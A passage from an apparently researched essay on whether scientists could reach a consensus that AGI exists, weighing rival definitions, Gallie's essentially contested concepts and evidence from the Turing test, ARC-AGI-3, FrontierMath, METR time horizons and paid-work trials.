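The definitions conflict over the systems examined so far. Aguilera Briones recalls that in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. The definitions don't conflict over every system, though. A pocket calculator fails all of them, and a machine that did everything better than everyone would pass nearly all of them. The argument that the conflict rules out a consensus holds only if the conflict lasts until 2040, which depends on how good AI is by then.

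### Is the disagreement about values?

Philosophers call a term a "thick concept" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone brave, for example, describes what they did and praises it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AGI is a thick concept because a definition of it has to say which tasks count and what makes a machine's behaviour good. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* concludes that a consensus on AGI would require agreement on political, social and ethical priorities.

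Fairness is a useful comparison because researchers have defined it mathematically in several incompatible ways. Collecting more data about a bank's lending algorithm won't settle which kind of fairness matters most.

However, some of the disagreement about AGI is factual. People who favour learning efficiency as the measure often do so because they doubt that a system with high scores on familiar tasks will cope with unfamiliar ones. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, someone who requires long-term memory because they think no one could hold down a job without it might change their mind after watching a system that lacks it do the job for a year. The same evidence wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that only a living creature can be intelligent.

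So more evidence should persuade some of the people who now disagree. Nobody knows how many, so it is hard to say how much this weakens the pessimistic argument.

### Gallie's endless disputes

*Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), is the best-known account of disputes that evidence can't end. It defines these as concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Its examples include art, democracy and social justice.

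Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style: one relies on speed, another on direction or spin. There are no points or judges. At any time one team has the largest and loudest group of supporters, who call it the champion, but the other teams' supporters still call their own team the true champion. They understand the rules and sincerely think their team plays best, and no general principle could settle the disagreement.

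Gallie gives seven conditions for such a concept. The judgements about AGI in this table are necessarily rough.

| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term praises an achievement | Sometimes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as memory, reasoning and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes |
| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Probably |
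| People know that others dispute their use of the term, and defend it | Yes, among researchers |
| The rival uses come from an original example that everyone accepts | Partly |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Unclear |

Whether AGI is essentially contested may depend on who is using the term, because of Gallie's condition about praise. He suspected that no "purely naturalistic concept", meaning one that only describes, would turn out to be essentially contested. A company that announces AGI is praising its product, but a forecaster who uses "AGI" for a system that beats a stated percentage of professionals at stated tasks is only describing the system, and anyone can check whether it meets that standard.

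It is also doubtful whether AGI meets Gallie's condition of an original example. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who want to build AGI with humanlike intelligence assume that human intelligence is the "real" kind. That would give the rival definitions a common model, and most of them do compare machines with people. But Pei Wang's definition, based on adaptation, needs no human model. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI fits several of Gallie's conditions but leaves this one undecided.

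Gallie included the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from merely confused terms, which people use for two or more things without noticing. If "AGI" is a confused term, the dispute should be easier to end. Researchers could ask separately whether a system can do most paid work and whether it learns as efficiently as a person, and they might agree on both answers. That would be a consensus about the system's abilities, but not about whether it is AGI.

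Even if AGI met all seven conditions, Gallie's theory wouldn't rule out a large majority. Gallie thought that evidence could rationally change some minds in an endless dispute, though no argument could convert everybody. In his example of rival teams, a brilliant performance by one team might give a wavering supporter of another a good reason to switch, while more committed supporters merely took notice. A scientific consensus doesn't require unanimity, though a very strict threshold, such as Vickers's 95%, might come close to requiring it.

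Gallie contrasts this with science, where most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out". Scientists can choose between rival hypotheses because they accept some general methods for doing so, even if they never fully agree on what those methods are. This is weak evidence against the premise that a consensus needs a shared criterion, because choosing a definition is only partly like choosing a hypothesis.

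### A mathematical version of the argument

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a bolder claim, which is that calling a system AGI without further details is "not false but undefined". To be meaningful, the claim has to take the form

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*)

where *A* is the system, *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is how often each task comes up, *Π* is the way of scoring performance and *B* is a budget of computing power, time and other resources. To count as AGI, the system must then meet nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks and robustness to small changes. Breadth, for example, means succeeding at a randomly chosen task with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the failure rate that the definition tolerates.

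Majumdar first shows that whether a system is AGI depends on the mix of tasks. In the proof, a system does one task well and another badly, so it passes a test made up only of the first and fails a test made up only of the second. This is true, but the result of a driving test also depends on which tasks it includes. Majumdar also cites a theorem that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task. That average includes vast numbers of tasks with no pattern to learn, and no serious definition of AGI requires a system to be good at those.

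Another of Majumdar's results concerns fragility. The paper claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose a definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. If testers replace a share *h* of the test with a task the system always fails, its failure rate becomes

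0.02 × (1 − *h*) + *h*

With *h* at 1%, the failure rate rises to about 3%, and the system still passes. It fails only when *h* exceeds about 8%. A tiny change makes a system fail only if it was already on the borderline. Majumdar's proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar flaw because it works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

Majumdar derives from Rice's theorem (1953) that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether it is AGI. The theorem covers every nontrivial property of what programs do, so it also implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Programmers can still prove that particular sorting programs work, and scientists would only have to judge particular AI systems. Whether the theorem applies to Majumdar's systems is also doubtful, because they have a fixed time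 limit and a tester could in principle run one on a task and see what it does.

It is still reasonable to ask people who say AGI exists to state the tasks, the scoring and the budget. Majumdar goes further and calls AGI timelines category errors, which is a fair criticism only of timelines that omit these details. The LEAP panel's definition specifies most of them.

A property can be relative without being controversial. A watch is waterproof only to a certain depth and for a certain time, yet people still agree that a good diver's watch is waterproof. Majumdar also argues that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality. Since most scientists take humans as their standard for general intelligence, this suggests that they don't mean a formal notion when they talk about AGI.

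### Agreement without a shared definition

The weakest premise of the pessimistic argument is that a consensus needs a shared criterion. One imaginary system, A, does most office work better than people, but it can't form lasting memories and needed enormous amounts of data to learn. Another, B, has neither weakness and can also do physical work.

| Definition | Is System A AGI? | Is System B AGI? |
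|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most paid work | Yes | Yes |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | No | Yes |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as a person | No | Yes |

Suppose 40% of scientists accept the definition based on paid work, 35% the one based on mental abilities and 25% the one based on learning. Then 40% will say that System A is AGI, and all of them will say that System B is. If a third system met the first two definitions but learned too slowly to meet the third, 75% would call it AGI. The scientists disagree about the definition equally in all three cases, but the share whose own definition is met changes.

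Agreement of this kind could come late. If a system meets the definition based on paid work in 2029 and none meets the one based on learning until 2038, scientists will argue for nine years even as AI keeps improving. Some scientists may also have requirements that no foreseeable machine will meet, such as being alive, and others reject the idea of a threshold altogether. If together they make up 10% of the field, agreement can't rise above 90%, though that would still be a consensus in the ordinary sense.

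The agreement might be only verbal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term hides that people mean different things by it. This would be a real problem if most scientists said that AGI existed but half of them meant only a very useful chatbot. It would matter much less for System B, because scientists who agreed that it was AGI would also agree about what it could do.

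Scientists can also agree that something exists while they dispute its boundary. Biologists have long argued about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that oak trees are. Likewise, researchers could disagree forever about how capable a system must be to count as AGI and still agree that some system is far beyond that point.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares progress towards AGI to a long drive in which the destination gets more ambiguous as the car approaches it. People driving to Chicago clearly haven't arrived while they are crossing Nebraska. In the suburbs, they might start to argue about whether they have arrived, because one of them means the city limits and another means the hotel. Their disagreement doesn't show that Chicago isn't real, and it ends when they reach the hotel.

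I think the comparison is a good answer to the claim that today's disputes prove AGI is meaningless. It is a weaker reason to expect the disputes to end soon, because it only works if all the passengers want to go to roughly the same place. If one means Chicago and another means Toronto, they will still disagree hours after the first has arrived. GPT-5's very uneven abilities suggest that some definitions of AGI may be that far apart. Growing disagreement isn't strong evidence that AGI is close, either, since people also argue more about a subject when it gets more attention.

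### Do people move the goalposts?

System B would produce agreement only if scientists kept their definitions, and they might replace those definitions instead. The *AI effect* is the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until machines can do it, and then to decide that it doesn't. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody made a computer play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking".

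According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Alan Turing thought that people are less tempted to see intelligence in a machine when they can explain and predict what it does, so experts would tend to explain away its apparent intelligence. That would make a scientific consensus harder to reach, because the experts are the people who have to agree. But experts can't predict a large language model's behaviour nearly as well as a checkers program's, so they may be less tempted to explain away the model's apparent intelligence.

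The AI effect has also changed how psychologists measure human intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how numerical calculation was once a major part of intelligence tests, such as those Thurstone published in 1938, but became less important as calculating machines developed. This may have been reasonable, since quick arithmetic had become less useful, but it shows that machines can change what experts count as intelligence.

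*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments in which the social psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the effect. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten were distinctively human, such as having a personality or being moral. About 800 people then read an article about either advances in AI or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they didn't rate logic or the other shared attributes lower.

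That makes it harder to use the experiments to predict what scientists will do. The participants gave more weight to what machines lack, but they didn't dismiss what machines can do. They were also judging what it means to be human rather than what it means to be intelligent, and they weren't a sample of scientists.

Other evidence is weaker. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a poll in which Americans were surprisingly reluctant to describe familiar technologies as AI, but that mostly shows how people label everyday products. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American, quotes a friend of the writer who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. That seems plausible to me, but we can't test it.

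### The reply that the old tests were bad

Critics of AI can reasonably reply that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence. A person who plays chess well has usually had to learn, plan and concentrate, so the skill is some evidence of wider abilities, but a chess program may play well without any of them. Chollet argues that talk of an AI effect confuses the process of intelligence with its product. The researchers needed intelligence to write the chess program, but the program itself might not have any.

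*AI Evaluation* (2014) similarly says that AI systems have solved tasks "without featuring intelligence". *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) calls moving the goalposts an "enabling and positive development". Researchers had expected that machines would need a real understanding of speech and vision, but engineers found ways to get good results without it, so it made sense to look for harder tests. It likewise makes sense to look for harder tests than the Turing test, which language models have arguably passed and which *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* treats as one piece of evidence among many.

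This defence works best for narrow systems. The critics of chess programs were right, since the programs could do nothing else. It is harder to say that engineers have found a way round the problem when one system proves theorems, writes software and drafts contracts. Chollet's objection to skills gained from huge amounts of training data would still apply, and only a system that learned new things as quickly as people do would fully answer it.

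One way to tell a fair critic from one who moves the goalposts is to check whether they say in advance what would change their mind. A researcher who said in 2025 that AI lacked lasting memory, and who accepts a system as AGI once it has that memory, hasn't moved the goalposts. By contrast, *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* describes people who keep narrowing intelligence to "those things that only humans can do". By that standard, no machine could ever be intelligent, so no result could count as evidence that one is.

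Language can also shift in favour of machines. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was too early, because plenty of people would still have objected in 2000, but his prediction may be coming true now, at least for some words. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) analysed large collections of text and found signs that people are increasingly willing to call AI creative, though it calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. The AI effect should instead lead people to reserve a quality like creativity for humans.

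I suspect that critics raising the standard for AGI will delay a consensus by some years but won't prevent one indefinitely. Fair critics will eventually run out of tests that the best systems fail, and the evidence that most scientists would keep raising the standard even then is weak.

### If scientists drop the term

Scientists might also stop asking whether AGI exists, even if they agree about everything AI can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* suggests that if researchers need a single unifying goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings" instead of AGI. A field that followed this advice would have little reason to decide whether anyone had achieved AGI.

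A widely anticipated technology can arrive without experts ever declaring that it has. In the 1990s people often talked about building an "information superhighway". They got something very similar, but by then people called it the internet, so no group of experts ever announced that the information superhighway had been achieved.

Attention is already moving to artificial superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that transformative creativity may mark its arrival. This means inventing entirely new ways of thinking, rather than finding new results within existing ones. If AI improves quickly, researchers might go straight from denying that AGI exists to arguing about superintelligence, without ever agreeing about AGI.

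Financial and legal interests could keep the term in use. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company continues to raise money on the promise of AGI. A decision that AGI has arrived could also affect companies' valuations and trigger regulation. As long as it could have these consequences, people will keep asking scientists whether AGI has been achieved.

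How much abandonment would lower the chance of a consensus depends on how one measures it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that by 2040 scientists no longer dispute that AI has broadly human-level abilities, and that in a third of those cases they have dropped the term. The chance that they openly declare a consensus on AGI is then at most

0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

or 40%. A poll could still find agreement in up to 60% of cases, since people can answer a question about a term they no longer use. Some of them would probably refuse to answer, though, on the grounds that the question no longer meant anything.

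## What tests can show

Tests can show what an AI system is able to do. By late 2026 the best systems could learn unfamiliar games and prove famous theorems, yet they still often failed at routine office work. No result has settled whether AGI exists, because each test measures something that only some scientists count as general intelligence. A strong result on a test should still persuade the scientists who count what it measures as general intelligence.

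### What makes a test good evidence

Passing a test is good evidence of general intelligence if the test measures the ability its designers had in mind, if a system can't pass it with memorised answers, if it covers a wide enough range of tasks, and if someone other than the system's developer runs it.

The first condition is hard to meet because a machine can have only one of two abilities that go together in people. A person who can answer doctoral-level science questions can also count the letters in a word. In early 2025, some models could answer such questions but miscounted the r's in "strawberry", according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

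Memorisation is a problem even when the questions are secret. A developer can have a model write and solve millions of similar questions, check the answers with a program, and then train on the reasoning that succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this happened, by accident or design, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzle tests. The puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the puzzles do. Gemini's training data presumably included many of them.

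AI systems can be more or less general. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Several tests together can cover a wider range of abilities than one can, as long as the same system takes them all.

Independent testing matters because a company chooses which of its results to publish. Science News reports that OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing its o3 model. After launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revised five of its published figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

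### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if people couldn't tell a machine from a human in conversation, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test in the form most researchers regard as standard. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the AI for the person half the time.

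| System | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and rarely typed more than five words. When GPT-4.5 used it, interrogators judged the model, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times out of four. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't simply guessing.

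GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test did not lead scientists to agree that AI had human-level intelligence, and Jones and Bergen didn't argue that it should. They call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something that any AI should know was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so GPT-4.5 had to hide much of its knowledge to pass.

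A critic could also object that the judges were not experts or that the test lasted only five minutes. Turing suggested the five-minute limit but left the choice of judges open, and Jones and Bergen propose longer tests with expert judges and money at stake. Scientists had not agreed in advance which version of the test would count, so nobody had to change their mind when a model passed this one.

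### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the best-known attempt to test Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The AI system being tested plays a series of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trial and error. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the later levels combine what the system had to learn in earlier ones. The official test of leading models uses 55 private games, which are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

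The foundation counts the actions a system takes to finish each level and compares them with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for the people who finished it. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. At 50 actions it would score 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt there. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels carry more weight.

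Because of the squaring, a score isn't the percentage of levels solved. A system would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the marks and failed the rest.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

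### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on the private games.

The difference was the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories so that earlier discoveries weren't lost.

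Memory affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

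There are good arguments for both numbers. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. Its settings are also general ones that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, rather than ones designed for these games. However, ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, which The Decoder reports was its answer to OpenAI in July. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

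A score achieved with a harness designed for particular games would be much weaker evidence. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the harness supplied a strategy that didn't transfer. That objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, but outsiders can't easily rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games.

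Newer models show the same gap. The figures below come from ARC Prize's list of results and its *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably this harness) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the Provider Adapter, all four models are nearly perfect, so their scores barely differ. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points. The right-hand column is the relevant one for scientists who want to know whether AI can learn such games, and the left-hand column for those who doubt that a model can manage its own memory.

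### Fewer actions than people

Using the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

The count includes only moves made in the game, not the thousands of possible moves a system can consider before making each one. Considering them costs money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Astra therefore used experience more efficiently than people, but it cost about 19 times as much per game as even a tester who completed the game.

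ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't think they represent the complexity of the real world. On the day of the results, Gary Marcus called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard later. The test is therefore better at showing that a system is not AGI than at showing that it is. The foundation describes the gap it measures as a moving target by definition, and it responds to a high score by building a harder test. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The earlier versions used puzzles that ordinary people could solve, but many people might fail a test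 of invention, so a system that also failed it could still be as generally intelligent as they are.

### Theorems and office work

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests something closer to everyday office procedures. The AGI Society collected these figures, which are OpenAI's own, along with scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks.

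Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. Most people would score zero on FrontierMath, and AutomationBench has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a good office worker would score above 41.4% on it. Still, an employer would expect someone who could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems to complete at least half of a set of office tasks.

The likely explanation is that AI does best when a computer can check the answer. A developer can let a model attempt a proof many times and reward only the attempts that work. This is much harder for a task whose success depends on what a client wanted but never wrote down.

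The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the most striking example of what AI can do in a field where results can be checked. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

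How much a proof like this says about AGI depends on the definition:

- It is strong evidence for anyone who thinks of AGI as an artificial scientist, though less strong than if Claude had worked alone. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as describing a process of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.
- It would add nothing to a score on the psychometric definition, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025.
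- It has little bearing on OpenAI's definition, since proving theorems is a tiny part of all paid work.
- Its bearing on learning efficiency is unclear, because outsiders don't know how much training and computing power Claude needed.

The AGI Society also points out that the best results come from different systems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and Astra helped put it into a checkable form. The Riemann proof came from a competitor's model. No single system therefore achieved all of AI's most impressive results in 2026, but a definition of *general* intelligence requires one system to do many things.

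### Time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to finish each task in a set. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's report put GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. In early 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were even further apart, at 14 and a half hours for 50% and about one hour for 80%.

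Length is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI. A model can complete a routine two-hour task but fail a ten-minute one because it always gets a particular step wrong. Failures therefore become less common only gradually as tasks get shorter, and tasks must be much shorter before the model succeeds on nearly all of them.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. GPT-5's two figures imply that its odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.76 each time the task length halves. The number of halvings *n* needed to reach 4 to 1 is given by

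1.76ⁿ = 4, so *n* ≈ 2.45

Halving 137 minutes 2.45 times gives 137 / 2^2.45, or about 25 minutes. The same curve gives rough values for stricter standards:

| Success rate | Odds | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about half a minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but they show why people can disagree so much about the same model. A programmer who can test code in seconds may accept a 50% success rate. A hospital that can't easily spot mistakes might insist on 99%, and GPT-5 could do almost nothing alone at that standard.

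The length of the tasks AI models can finish has grown quickly since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more.

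Equal growth in the horizon can also reflect unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

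Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. For its November 2026 update, METR added some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

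### Older tests and ten newer tasks

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared what was known about Astra with tests researchers had proposed over many decades. The tests include the Turing test; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design; the Coffee Test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and the Employment Test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid to do.

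The comparison mostly shows that there was little direct evidence. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, and it found that several other abilities had never been tested directly in Astra. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so a system could pass several tests without settling whether it is AGI.

The society's comparison also covers ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. A system should be able to:

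1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies without making things up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
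8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks require work of prize-winning quality, so a system that did the other seven would still need to do one of those three. Few people could do even one of them, which makes the test harder in some ways than matching a well-educated adult.

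Astra's results are most relevant to the fourth and tenth tasks. It learned unfamiliar games quickly, though they were much simpler than most commercial ones, and it helped formalise the Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann proof might satisfy some judges on the ninth task, but Claude produced it.

The list is valuable because a critic of AI helped write it in advance, and anyone who accepted it in 2024 would find it awkward to reject a system that passed. But its wording is vague, so two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a biography is "engaging" or a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

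### Evidence from real work

Tests of paid work are the most relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. In OpenAI's own test of this kind, GDPval, experts compare AI's work with that of professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

METR's test-design task comes close to a workplace trial because the judges were people who might have used the results. A more convincing trial would give AI systems and professionals the same paid jobs, hide who did each one, and record how often the client accepted the work. The jobs would need to include vague instructions and changes of plan. David Rein of METR told Science News in 2025 that even excellent scores on the bar exam or medical boards gave few guarantees of expert performance in messy conditions.

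A success rate in such a trial wouldn't translate directly into labour saved. Suppose an office has 100 tasks that each take a person an hour. An AI system completes 41 correctly, but someone must spend 15 minutes checking each of the 100 results and an hour redoing each of the 59 failures. The total is

100 × 0.25 + 59 × 1 = 84 hours

so a system that does 41% of the tasks saves only 16% of the work. If it completed 95 of them, the total would fall to 30 hours and the saving would rise to 70%. Much of the economic benefit could therefore arrive late and quite suddenly, as success rates approach 100%. Economists who rely on employment figures might see little for years and then change their minds quickly.

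Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Laws can keep people in jobs that AI could do, and a company might blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Whether AI replaces workers therefore depends partly on the economy, which makes it weaker evidence of intelligence than it first appears.

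Learning on the job is even harder to test. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, remembers the corrections and is much better after six months. AI systems can do something similar within a single game. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns new games only through its working text and its own files, where it records confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable programs. Its underlying model is not trained on the test games. The system uses a freely available model, runs on one graphics card, and scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. This result shows that notes can support a lot of learning over a few hours, but not whether they would be enough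 for a job that lasts years, where the files might run to thousands of pages and many old rules would be out of date.

A useful trial would put an AI system and several new employees in the same job for six months and compare how much each improved on tasks they hadn't seen before. If the AI improved as much as the employees did, researchers who think it lacks lasting memory would have to explain why this no longer mattered.

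The table matches each kind of evidence with the people it should persuade, and gives a result that would answer the most common objection.

| Evidence | Whom it should persuade | Usual objection | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | People who judge intelligence by conversation | It rewards seeming human, and the judges were not experts | Well-paid experts can't identify the AI after days of demanding questions |
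| ARC-AGI-3 | People who define intelligence as efficient learning | The games are simple, and developers may train on similar ones | A model released before a new kind of test learns it as efficiently as people |
| Famous proofs | People who expect AGI to do original science | Mathematics is one field, with checkable answers | One system chooses its own problems and makes major discoveries in several sciences |
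| Time horizons | People who care about long, independent work | Most tasks are software, and 50% is unreliable | 99% success on week-long tasks that require judgement |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Critics who accepted the list in advance | The standards are vague | Judges chosen beforehand pass one system on at least eight tasks |
| Paid-task trials | Employers, and economists who accept OpenAI's definition | The tasks are too tidy, and people fix the mistakes | Clients accept unaided AI work as often as professionals' work, without knowing which is which |
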